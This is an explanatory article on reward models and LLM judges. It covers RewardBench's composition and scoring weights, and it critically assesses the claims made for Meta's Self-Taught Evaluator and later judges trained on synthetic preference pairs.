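# What reward-model benchmarks show about self-taught judges

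## Reward models, LLM judges and how RewardBench scores them

A reward model is a model, nearly always a language model, that scores another language model's answers or picks the better of two. Companies that train chatbots rely on reward models because a training run requires far more judgments than people could give. Most reward models learn from comparisons that people made. A self-taught judge is a language model meant to learn to compare answers without those human comparisons, using examples and reasoning that language models wrote. Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator, from August 2024, is a prominent example.

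The evidence for such a judge is usually its score on a public test, most often RewardBench. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released RewardBench in March 2024. The benchmark reduces 2,985 comparisons to one percentage, which can differ by several points from the share of comparisons that a model got right.

### Preference pairs and scalar reward models

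The field's basic data is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, describes the usual way of collecting these pairs. Labelers see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, sometimes also grading how much better it is. Some developers have a language model choose instead.

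To make the commonest kind of reward model, developers copy a language model and swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number, a scalar. Call that number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. Training ties the numbers to the pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers answer 1 to answer 2. If the reward model gives answer 1 a score of 2.0 and answer 2 a score of 1.0, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a score on its own means little. The training loss for each pair is log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler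 chose answer 1 and 1.31 if the labeler chose answer 2. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss across all pairs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) provides a second way to get a scalar score. It trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The chatbot's score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before, times a constant. Many models on the early RewardBench leaderboard were ordinary DPO chatbots that Ai2 evaluated using this score.

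### LLM judges

A large language model (LLM) judge receives a prompt, two answers and instructions, usually writes out some reasoning, and then gives a verdict for one of the answers. Any capable chatbot can serve as a judge with a suitable prompt, and developers can also train one for the purpose. Lambert and colleagues reserve the term "generative reward modeling" for cases where the verdicts are used in training, and call the general practice LLM-as-a-judge. Self-taught judges are a type of LLM judge. They take more compute to run than a scalar model because they generate text for every comparison, but developers can inspect that text, filter it and train on it.

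### Best-of-N and RLHF

Reward models and judges have two main uses. One is best-of-N, in which a developer samples N answers to the same prompt from a language model (the policy), ranks them with the reward model and keeps the top one. The policy doesn't change. With a scalar model, this takes N scores. A judge that only compares two answers at a time needs a tournament. For 8 answers, a knockout takes 7 comparisons and comparing every pair takes 28.

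In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This loop repeats many times. If the reward model unduly favors long answers, for example, the policy drifts toward them, and soon the reward model is scoring text unlike anything in its training pairs. The method is still called RLHF even when the feedback comes from a model.

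### What RewardBench contains

Before 2024, researchers usually tested a new reward model by measuring its agreement with test data from earlier RLHF projects. Lambert and colleagues note that labelers disagree so often in those data that accuracy tops out at around 60 to 70%. Several of the newer training sets had no test portion. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one answer was better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or factual error in the other, and they assembled 2,985 of them in four sections.

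| Section | Subset | Items | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (358) | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B, similar average length |
| | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 |
| | MT-Bench Easy | 28 | rated 10 | rated 1 |
| | MT-Bench Medium | 40 | rated 9 | rated 2 to 5 |
| Chat Hard (456) | MT-Bench Hard | 37 | rated 7 or 8 | rated 5 or 6 |
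| | LLMBar Natural | 100 | better of two ordinary answers | the worse one |
| | LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | follows the instruction | answers a closely related instruction |
| | LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | follows the instruction | answers a similar instruction written by GPT-4 |
| | LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | follows the instruction | deliberately unhelpful GPT-4 output |
| | LLMBar Manual | 46 | follows the instruction | hand-made trick answer |
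| Safety (740) | Refusals Dangerous | 100 | refusal | dangerous text |
| | Refusals Offensive | 100 | refusal | offensive text |
| | XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | refusal | compliance |
| | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | compliance | refusal |
| | Do Not Answer | 136 | harmless answer | harmful answer |
| Reasoning (1,431) | PRM Math | 447 | reference solution | wrong solution from a GPT-4 variant |
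| | HumanEvalPack | 984 | correct code | the same code with a bug |

HumanEvalPack consists of six subsets of 164 items, one each for C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The chosen and rejected programs often differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The XSTest Should Respond items are harmless questions that contain alarming words, and they test whether a model favors refusals regardless of the question.

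Few of these labels record a human preference in the ordinary sense. In the AlpacaEval subsets, the chosen answer comes from the stronger of two models, and in the MT-Bench subsets, GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Lambert and colleagues list the lack of human preference data among the benchmark's limitations. The team did read the pairs and remove bad ones, including about 10% of those from MT-Bench, with a rule against skipping a pair merely because it was hard. One removed pair consisted of two recipes for chocolate chip cookies, one of which called for 16 chocolate chips. In MT-Bench Hard, the two answers mostly differed in style, and the team kept the existing label if there was some reason for it.

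One pair that survived, from MT-Bench Medium in the Chat section, has a prompt that asks how many times the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph about the Amazon. The chosen answer gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected answer gives 1, 2 and 1. The paragraph contains "Amazon" seven times, so both answers are wrong, but the label is defensible because 2 is closer than 1. Most Chat pairs are easier to judge, because a much stronger model wrote the chosen answer. The January 2024 version of GPT-4, used as a judge, scored 95.3% on the section.

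Chat Hard pairs, at least those from LLMBar, work differently. In an invented pair in the style of the Neighbor subset, the prompt asks for one sentence on how bicycle gears work. The chosen answer is a flat sentence about chains and sprockets of different sizes. The rejected answer is a polished set of steps for shifting gears on a hill, with a friendly opening and sound advice, but it answers a different question. A judge that rewards polish will pick the rejected answer. The same version of GPT-4 got 56.7% on Neighbor, where random guessing would get 50%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got 32.8%.

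### From items to a score

A reward model scores both answers in each item, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score. For an LLM judge, the item counts as a win if the judge prefers the chosen answer. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins, so the size of the gap between a reward model's two scores doesn't affect it.

RewardBench computes a section score by averaging over all prompts, so each subset counts in proportion to its number of items. According to the project's README, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *RewardBench* entry, a plain average over subsets would give too much weight to small ones such as those from MT-Bench. GPT-4's Chat Hard results show the effect. It got about 31 of the 37 MT-Bench items right, 91 of the 100 in LLMBar Natural, and 76 of 134, 65 of 92, 41 of 47 and 35 of 46 in the four adversarial subsets. Its total is 339 of 456, or 74.3%, while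 a plain average of the six percentages would be 77.6%.

Reasoning is an exception. Its math items get extra weight so that math and code count equally, although there are more than twice as many code items. GPT-4 scored 76.3% on math and 97.6% on code, so its Reasoning score is 86.9%. It would have been 90.9% if every item had counted equally.

The overall score is then a plain average of the sections:

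$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \frac{\text{Math} + \text{Code}}{2}\right)$$

GPT-4's four category scores average (95.3 + 74.3 + 87.2 + 86.9) / 4 = 85.9. It got about 2,629 of the 2,985 items right, or 88%. Both figures are correct, but the average weights each category equally, while the percentage weights each item equally.

Chat has 12% of the items and Reasoning has 48%, but each makes up a quarter of the score. One Chat item is worth 0.070 points, about five and a half times as much as one code item, which is worth 0.013. Two judges that each made 100 mistakes would both get 96.6% of the items right, but their scores could differ by several points. A judge with all its mistakes in Chat would score 93.0, while one with all its mistakes in code would score 98.7.

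There is a decent case for weighting the sections equally, since the number of items in each reflects how much usable data existed, not how much the skill matters to a chatbot. Code has nearly three times as many items as ordinary chat because HumanEvalPack covers six languages. But with equal weights, much of the difference between good judges on RewardBench comes from the 456 items in Chat Hard, most of them from LLMBar. Among the ten models that score above 80 in the paper's full results, Chat scores lie within about 7 points of each other, while Chat Hard scores spread over 23.

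(The published Safety scores depart slightly from the stated rule. They come out right if one swaps the two XSTest counts, giving the should-refuse items a weight of 250 and the should-respond items a weight of 154. ArmoRM, a scalar reward model built on Llama 3 and the leader in the 2024 paper, got about 670 of the 740 Safety items right, or 90.5%, and the table has 92.2. The swap raises ArmoRM's overall score by about 0.4 points and lowers GPT-4's by about 0.1. That is small, but so are some of the gaps that people have drawn conclusions from.)

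### The prior sets

RewardBench originally had a fifth section, called "prior sets", made up of older test data that researchers already used. It contained 6,192 items from Anthropic's Helpful data, 221 from Anthropic's HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) set, 1,741 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and 9,000 from OpenAI's summarization work. Together they are almost six times the size of the other four sections combined. The section score was an unweighted average of the four sets' scores, because weighting by prompt would have let the summarization data dominate the score.

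The prior sets counted half as much as each of the other four sections in the overall score. Lead author Nathan Lambert set this in the leaderboard's code, with weights of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. He and his colleagues justify the lower weight by saying that the data is noisy and the tasks are not clearly defined. Some reward models had also trained on the training portions of the same datasets.

Many models had no results on the prior sets, so the leaderboard averaged their other four sections. Since nearly all models do worse on the prior sets, a missing result was an advantage. A user pointed this out on Hugging Face (Haoxiang-Wang, in *Separate Scores*). ArmoRM scored 89.0 with the prior sets and would have scored 90.8 without them, yet it ranked below a model with 89.0 that had no results on them. Lambert first pointed to a button for hiding the section, then replied, "Prior sets is now off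 by default." The exchange is undated, but the change must have come after ArmoRM's base model was released in April 2024. In a copy of the old leaderboard code, in a commit by Shane, the prior-sets box is unticked when the page opens, and the score is then the plain mean of the other four sections.

The NAACL conference version of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) still gives the prior sets half weight. The same model can therefore have two RewardBench scores, such as 84.3 and 85.9 for the January 2024 GPT-4. The 2024 paper also mixes the two kinds of score. It lists ArmoRM at 89.0 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 88.1, but Gemini has no prior-set results, so its score covers only the other four sections. On those four sections, ArmoRM leads by 2.7 points instead of 0.9.

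### What the benchmark was for

Lambert and colleagues present RewardBench as a way to survey reward models, which developers had hardly ever examined, though they documented their chatbots in detail. A common test could show which reward models reject every borderline request, which wrongly prefer off-topic answers, and how size or base model affects the results. Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement recommends the leaderboard to researchers for understanding what reward models can do and for designing experiments. The section and subset scores serve this diagnostic purpose better than the overall average does.

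RewardBench gained users quickly. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert reported in 2024 that people at Apple, Google, Databricks, Perplexity, Nvidia and Cohere had used it. He attributed its adoption to its narrow purpose, simple code and lack of competitors.

The 2024 RewardBench paper acknowledges that models might have trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data, and that the formats of the reasoning items might contain accidental cues to the right answer. It also leaves unresolved whether a higher score on RewardBench means a better policy after RLHF. The launch announcement had already left that question to future research, and the paper calls connecting the two a crucial next step. Experiments with best-of-N and PPO were under way when the paper appeared, but it contains no results from them. The question matters because the tasks differ. A RewardBench item has two fixed answers, often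 from models of very different strength, and the reward model is tested on a single comparison between them. In best-of-N it has to rank many answers from a single policy, which tend to resemble each other, and in RLHF the answers change as the policy learns what scores well.

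## The Self-Taught Evaluator and the argument built on its score

Five months after RewardBench was released, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, used it in *Self-Taught Evaluators* to argue that a judge could learn without human preference labels. They give two reasons for wanting such a judge. Human comparisons are expensive, especially for code and mathematics, where the labelers need expertise. The comparisons also go out of date as newer models write better answers than the ones people compared.

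The method needs a large pool of prompts and a seed model from which to start training. The seed here was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Meta's open chatbot with 70 billion parameters. The main idea is to produce two answers to each prompt so that the better one is known before anyone reads them.

### Making the pairs

The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged conversations between ChatGPT and its users. Wang and colleagues used another model, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, to sort the prompts into categories such as coding, creative writing and brainstorming. They kept 20,582 from the reasoning category, expecting these to be hard. Most of the selected prompts are under 500 tokens, and they contain more logic and science than WildChat as a whole, which has more about relationships and entertainment.

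Mixtral then wrote both answers to each prompt. For the chosen answer, the researchers gave Mixtral only the prompt. For the rejected one, they showed it the prompt and the first answer, then asked it to write a modified prompt that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical" and a good answer to that modified prompt. The second answer is competent but addresses a slightly different question from the original. The researchers labeled it worse for that reason alone and did not later check whether it was.

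Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model for a bad answer to the original prompt. The resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, against 83.8 with modified prompts, probably because deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot. The choice of prompts mattered about as much. In a separate comparison, a judge trained on data from WildChat's coding prompts scored 79.4, and one trained on data from its reasoning prompts scored 83.5.

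### Judging, filtering and retraining

In each round of training, the current judge receives a prompt and the two answers in random order, and generates 15 separate judgments using the same instructions that RewardBench uses for LLM judges. The researchers discard every judgment whose verdict doesn't match the synthetic label, then add one of the remaining judgments, picked at random, to the training set. If none remain, they leave the pair out of that round. They also balance the set so that answer A and answer B are correct equally often, which keeps the judge from learning to favor one position.

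They then fine-tune Llama to produce the surviving judgments when given the prompts and answers. The training loss covers only the text of the judgment, so the model isn't trained to write the answers. In each new round, the improved judge writes new judgments, and Wang and colleagues use them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original seed model rather than the judge itself. They expected the training set to grow over the rounds, as better judges reached the right verdict on pairs that earlier ones had got wrong.

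There was no trained judge yet in the first round, and Mixtral wrote both the answers and the judgments. Llama wrote the judgments from the second round on. This affects how far the judge can be called "self-taught", because the first round produced 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained on RewardBench. When the researchers used Llama for both jobs in the first round, the gain was 6.0 points.

### One pair through the loop

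Suppose a user asks: "My ferry leaves at 14:20 and the crossing takes 3 hours 50 minutes. The port I'm going to is an hour ahead. What time will it be there when I land?" Mixtral answers 19:10 and shows its working. It then writes a modified prompt in which the port is an hour behind, and gives an equally tidy answer of 17:10. The training pair consists of the original question with 19:10 as the chosen answer and 17:10 as the rejected one.

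Mixtral now judges the pair 15 times. Suppose nine judgments favor 17:10, perhaps because that answer explains time zones at greater length, and six favor 19:10. Four of the six calculate the arrival time correctly, but two prefer 19:10 only because the answer is "clearer". The filter checks only the verdict, so it deletes the nine and keeps all six. One of the six becomes a training example, with a one in three chance of containing a bad reason. In the second round, the new judge gets the pair right 13 times out of 15, mostly by calculating the arrival time. One of those 13 judgments replaces the old example, and training starts again from the seed model.

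A training example in Wang and colleagues' appendix is less clear-cut. The user asked for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers use the same formula and get 35%, but the first calls the result a percentage difference and the second calls it a percentage increase. The judge gives both full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, then picks the first because its term is supposedly more specific. This choice matches the label, so the judgment stayed in the training data. But "increase" is, if anything, the more exact word for this calculation, and it's hard to see why the second answer is worse.

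With 15 attempts per pair, the filter removes few pairs unless the judge is almost always against the label. If each judgment has probability p of agreeing with the label, the chance that at least one of them agrees is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{15}$$

For a judge that guesses, p is 0.5 and the chance is 99.997%. If p is only 0.1, the chance is still 79%. So even when a label is wrong and the judge picks the right answer nine times out of ten, the pair will usually enter the training set, along with a judgment in favor of the wrong answer. The filter is much better at choosing among judgments than at catching bad labels, and the method depends on most labels being right to begin with.

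### The headline result

Over five rounds, the RewardBench score rose from the seed's 75.4 to 83.9, 86.0, 87.5, 87.7 and finally 88.3. The last figure is the average of two runs, one with the chosen answer always in first position (85.5) and one with it always in second (91.1). Sampling 32 judgments for each item and taking the majority verdict gave 88.7. (The paper's text credits the 88.7 to the third-round judge, while its table lists it under the fifth.)

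Wang and colleagues conclude that their judge outperforms GPT-4, which scored 84.3 in their table, and matches the top reward models trained on labeled data. Their closest example of such a model is Nvidia's scalar reward model, which is also built on Llama 3 70B and scored 88.8. Nvidia trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities.

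In a more direct comparison, the researchers ran their training loop on about 10,000 HelpSteer2 annotations instead of the synthetic pairs. Human labels scored higher on RewardBench after one round (85.6 to 83.9), but the synthetic pairs scored higher after four (87.7 to 87.0). Mixing the two in a single round gave at most 85.8, barely more than human labels alone. On this benchmark, at least, the two kinds of data seem nearly interchangeable.

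Gains were smaller on tests that use human judgments as the answer key. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, compared with 79.1% for GPT-4. Accuracy on HelpSteer2's validation data rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Some of this difference is to be expected, since human labelers often disagree. But on MT-Bench alone, five rounds of training appear to have improved the judge only slightly.

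Public accounts of the result made claims beyond what the score measured. In October 2024, Meta (2024) released a version trained with DPO and described it as better than GPT-4, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemini-Pro "despite not using any human annotation in training data creation". In *Meta releases AI model that can check other AI models' work*, Paul (2024) reported for Reuters that self-improving models could remove the need for RLHF and its expert annotators. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, told Reuters that a model's ability to teach and evaluate itself was "basically crucial" to reaching a superhuman level of AI.

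### The same argument for later judges

Meta's researchers made a similar case for EvalPlanner, a judge that writes a plan for comparing the answers and then follows it. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) reused 17,588 of the Self-Taught Evaluator's WildChat pairs and added 4,141 mathematics pairs, in which the chosen answer had the correct final result and the rejected answer did not. They reported a RewardBench score of 93.9, a record for generative reward models, and stressed that rival judges had trained on up to 30 times as much data, typically with human labels. Their table lists the Self-Taught Evaluator at 90.0, probably the score of the version Meta released in October.

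J1 used the same synthetic data as EvalPlanner but trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that the 70-billion-parameter version scored 93.3 on RewardBench, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The conference version (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a 32-billion-parameter judge, also trained only on synthetic data, that beat those two models and OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks.

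*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, late 2025) extends the argument to images. The researchers had an 11-billion-parameter Llama model write image descriptions and insert errors into some of them, then trained it on those of its own judgments that preferred the unaltered versions. For questions with short answers, they treated the model's most frequent answer as the better one. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges of answers about images, rose from 0.38 to 0.51 according to the abstract, and to 0.538 in the full results. GPT-4o scored higher overall, at 0.624, but the abstract's statement that the judge often outperforms larger models, including GPT-4o, is true of some categories.

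### The argument in five premises

All of these papers report a large gain over the seed model, name stronger or better-resourced models that the judge outperformed, and note that no human labeled the training pairs. Concluding from these results that models can take over the work of human labelers requires five premises.

1. No human labels were used. This is true of the synthetic pairs in the narrow sense that no person marked one answer as better. But people wrote the WildChat prompts, and Wang and colleagues say that their method needs a seed model that is already reasonably aligned with human preferences. The premise is weaker if that alignment came from human labels at an earlier stage.

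2. The scores really match. Two scores can be compared only if they cover the same sections and if the difference between them is larger than the noise. The 84.3 for GPT-4 includes RewardBench's prior sets, while the 88.3 for the Self-Taught Evaluator doesn't. Five random shuffles of the answer order produced scores from 88.3 to 88.9 for the same judge, a range wider than its distance from some of the models that it supposedly beat or matched.

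3. The test is independent of the training data. Training on the test items would obviously violate this, but so might training on different items made by the same recipe, such as good answers to the wrong question. Choosing a model by its test score is another route. Wang and colleagues selected theirs on held-out data, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues selected J1 by its accuracy on RewardBench, and Lin and colleagues kept training until results on their two benchmarks leveled off. Any labels in the benchmark then have some influence on the finished judge, although choosing among a few versions of a model usually inflates a score much less than training on the test would.

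4. The result holds on harder pairs. A judge can do well on answers from models of very different strength without being able to separate two good answers. Developers need the second ability more as their models improve.

5. Accuracy predicts usefulness. A judge that picks the better answer more often should also train a better policy or select better answers for users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the accuracy of evaluation, and Saha and colleagues leave the use of their judge in RLHF to future work.

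### What each conclusion needs

Readers can accept part of the argument without accepting all of it, because the papers' results can support several conclusions of different strength. A premise that defeats one conclusion may be irrelevant to another.

| Conclusion | No human labels | Scores match | Independent test | Harder pairs | Accuracy predicts usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training raised this judge's RewardBench score | | | | | |
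| Training improved this judge | | | needed | | |
| Synthetic pairs trained it as well as human labels did | needed | needed | needed | | |
| It judges as well as GPT-4 | | needed | needed | needed | |
| It can replace a reward model trained on human labels in RLHF | | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Human labels can be replaced | needed | needed | needed | needed | needed |

A gain of almost 13 points on RewardBench is far too large to be an accident of answer order or scoring, but the judge could have merely learned to recognize the kind of pair that RewardBench contains. HelpSteer2 is a useful check because people rated its answers and no one produced the worse ones by modifying a prompt. The gain of 5.5 points there is good evidence of some wider improvement. This conclusion would hold even if the labels had come from people, if GPT-4 were still the better judge, or if the judge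 were useless for training. It would also hold if the judge did poorly on harder pairs, but it would then apply more narrowly.

The test's independence also affects the comparison with human labels. If the synthetic pairs resemble the test more closely than the HelpSteer2 pairs do, that advantage could easily explain the synthetic data's lead of less than a point. The same lead would be much better evidence on a test that resembled neither dataset.

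Whether the judge is as good as GPT-4 is a separate question from where its labels came from. A company looking for a cheaper judge might not care about the labels, and would mainly want to know how the judge compares with GPT-4 on the company's own pairs, which are probably harder than RewardBench's. If the company wants to use the judge for RLHF, the premise about usefulness also has to be true.

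The conclusion closest to the Reuters report, that human labels can be replaced, depends on every premise of the argument. It also generalizes from a small number of experiments. Wang and colleagues trained only a 70-billion-parameter model and note that they didn't study whether the method works on smaller ones. Weaker versions of the conclusion could hold even if one of the premises is false. If the seed model's ability to judge came from earlier human labels, the method may still let developers collect such labels once and reuse them, which would save a good deal of money. If accuracy turns out to be a poor guide to how useful a judge is in training, a self-taught judge could still replace people in comparing finished chatbots, a task much closer to the one RewardBench measures.

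## What "without human labels" means

Wang and colleagues make their claim in two strengths. In the introduction to their paper, they write that the method uses no human-annotated preferences "in the training loop". In the abstract, they describe an approach "without human annotations", with no mention of the loop. Readers could take the phrase in at least four ways:

1. No person labeled the preference pairs that trained the judge.
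2. No human preference labels went into any model involved, including the seed model and the model that wrote the pairs.
3. No person wrote any of the data.
4. No human labels guided the choice of recipe, such as which prompts to use or how to make the worse answers.

These claims are largely independent. A developer could train a judge entirely on synthetic pairs after testing dozens of recipes against human labels.

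### The training loop

The Self-Taught Evaluator satisfies the narrowest claim, since its labels come from the way Mixtral produced the two answers. Wang and colleagues saved a version of the judge every 100 training steps and chose among the versions by accuracy and position bias on a held-out set, but they don't specify where that set's labels came from. Those labels were presumably synthetic in the main experiment. In the experiments that mixed synthetic and human data, the researchers chose partly by performance on HelpSteer2's validation data, which people had rated.

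Mathematics pairs like those added for EvalPlanner are a borderline case. Nobody compares the two answers, but the label depends on a reference answer, which a person may well have supplied. A reference answer supplied by a person is a human label of correctness, though not of preference. It also takes much less work than comparing answers by hand, because one reference answer can label any number of pairs.

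### The models behind the loop

The seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had already learned from many human judgments. In its April 2024 launch announcement, Meta (2024) said it had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. PPO and DPO used preference rankings, and the human annotators' work went through several rounds of quality checks. Meta also said that, for safety training, people rated which of the model's responses was better and safer. According to the model card, the fine-tuning data included over 10 million human-annotated examples, about a thousand times the size of HelpSteer2, but Meta doesn't specify how many were comparisons.

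Meta also reported that preference training helped Llama with reasoning and code. Before this training, the model sometimes produced the right reasoning for a hard question but couldn't select it. It learned to do so from the rankings, and selecting the right answer is very close to what a judge does.

Much less is public about Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, which generated the pairs and the first round of judgments. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1* describes it only as an "instruct fine-tuned" version of the base model, and the launch announcement, *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024), does not describe the fine-tuning data. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports that the smaller Mixtral 8x7B Instruct was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on a "paired feedback dataset", but does not say whether the feedback came from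 people or from a model. The larger Mixtral was probably trained similarly.

The second claim is false for the Self-Taught Evaluator because of Llama alone. Every round of training restarts from Llama, so every version of the judge directly inherits Llama's preference training. Based on its RewardBench score, Llama already had about two thirds of the final judge's margin over guessing, though much of that may come from pretraining on ordinary text and not from preference labels.

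The Safety results suggest that the loop partly brings out standards the seed model already had. Wang and colleagues trained on reasoning prompts, yet the Safety score rose from 69.2 to 91.5 in five rounds, nearly as large a gain as in Chat Hard. When Llama wrote all the answers and judgments itself, one round raised Safety to 85.0. The judge probably learned to apply what Llama had picked up in its own safety training, since off-target answers to reasoning questions seem unlikely to teach a model when to prefer a refusal. The effect is erratic, however. When Llama judged pairs that Mixtral had written, one round raised Safety only to 72.8.

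A cleaner test would start the same loop from a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned only on example answers, with no preference training. Wang and colleagues didn't do this, and they list the need for an already aligned seed model as a limitation. Their experiment measures how much a judge can improve after human preference training, but it doesn't test whether a judge could learn the task without that training.

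### Human-written data

The method uses some text that people wrote, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge by listing "human-written user instructions" as an input. People also wrote the judging instructions, the template for producing modified prompts, and presumably most of the 15 trillion tokens of public text used to pretrain Llama 3. Almost no language model would qualify if "without human labels" meant that people wrote none of the data. The user instructions are the only part that a developer has to collect specially for the judge, and a company with a working chatbot accumulates them anyway.

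### Choosing the recipe

The fourth claim is harder to assess, because Wang and colleagues compared recipes by RewardBench score. They tried four sources of training data, two ways of making the worse answer, and three ways of dividing the writing and judging between Mixtral and Llama. In each comparison, the main recipe uses the option that did best on RewardBench, by 2.5 to 3.9 points. The paper also gives no rule for stopping after five rounds, when the score was highest.

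People vetted RewardBench's pairs, so choosing a recipe by its score lets in some human judgment. It is also a mild form of tuning on the test. The three comparisons allow 24 combinations, so even choosing among all of them would give the judge less than five bits of information from the test, while training on the test items could give it thousands of labels. Luck can't have added much either. A RewardBench score in this range has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so if four recipes were equally good, the winner would look about 0.7 points better than it was. The actual gaps are several times larger. It also isn't certain that the researchers used the scores to choose, since they had another reason to pick reasoning prompts (their expected difficulty) and may have run some of the comparisons after choosing.

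A more serious possibility is that the winning recipe is especially good for RewardBench and has a smaller advantage elsewhere. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal this, because the advantage on RewardBench would be real. Comparing the recipes on a different benchmark would help, but if people had labeled that benchmark, the choice would still depend on human labels. Held-out synthetic pairs can't replace such a benchmark, because deliberately bad answers are easy to spot and a judge trained on them would probably do very well on more of them. Researchers need a standard from outside the recipe to find out which kind of synthetic pair is most useful, and in practice this usually involves people.

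### Human labels in the same loop

For their comparison of synthetic and human labels, Wang and colleagues turned HelpSteer2's ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity into preferences with a weighted sum:

$$0.65\,\text{help} + 0.8\,\text{correct} + 0.45\,\text{coherent} + 0.55\,\text{complex} - 0.4\,\text{verbose}$$

An answer that is one point more helpful than its rival but two points more verbose, and otherwise equal, loses by 0.15. The rest of the training loop was the same.

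| Training data | Rounds | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 0 | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic pairs | 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Synthetic pairs | 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Synthetic pairs | 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
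| HelpSteer2, Nvidia's scalar model | – | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

The paper's claim of superior performance without human labels compares a score of 88.3 after five rounds of training on synthetic data with 85.6 after one round on human-labeled data. After four rounds each, the gap is 0.7 points. The judge trained on synthetic data scores higher in Chat and Chat Hard, while the one trained on human data scores higher in Safety and, by about 3 points, in Reasoning, even though the synthetic pairs came from reasoning prompts. Nvidia's scalar model, trained on the same human dataset, scored higher than either judge. The choice between a scalar model and an LLM judge seems to matter at least as much here as the source of the labels.

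The mixing experiments show that a gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence of a real difference. In these one-round runs, synthetic data alone scored 83.5. Mixtures with synthetic-to-human ratios of 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5 scored 83.3, 84.2 and 84.7, but 1:2 and 5:1 both scored 85.8. There's no sensible reason for the 5:1 mixture to beat the 2:1 mixture by 2.5 points when synthetic data alone scored about the same as the 2:1 mixture. The most likely explanation is that scores vary by a point or two from one training run to the next.

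The researchers also used human labels only at the start. They fine-tuned a model on HelpSteer2, had it write judgments for the synthetic pairs, and trained the judge on those judgments. The judge scored 87.0 after one round and 86.6 after two. Synthetic data alone took three rounds to pass 87, so the human labels saved some time but did not clearly produce a better judge.

These results are good evidence that a developer who starts from Llama-3-70B-Instruct can get a high RewardBench score without about 10,000 annotations like HelpSteer2's. They are much weaker evidence about human labels in general. The two datasets differ in their prompts, answers and size as well as their labels, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels. To isolate it, people would have to label the same synthetic pairs, or a model would have to label the HelpSteer2 answers. A larger human dataset, or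 one in which experts compared answers to hard questions, might do better. Wang and colleagues report the HelpSteer2-trained judge's results only on RewardBench, not on the two tests with human answer keys.

### "Zero" and "self-evolving" judges

Later researchers have used similar terms for judges trained on human preferences. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TIR-Judge, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It can write and run Python code while it compares answers, for instance to count the letters in a response. Its 26,361 training examples include 4,000 from HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, and 1,000 from the safety dataset SafeRLHF. The paper also describes several coding and mathematics sets as human-labeled. Counting those would raise the human-labeled share from 19% to about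 45%, though their labels may well record a correct solution rather than a preference.

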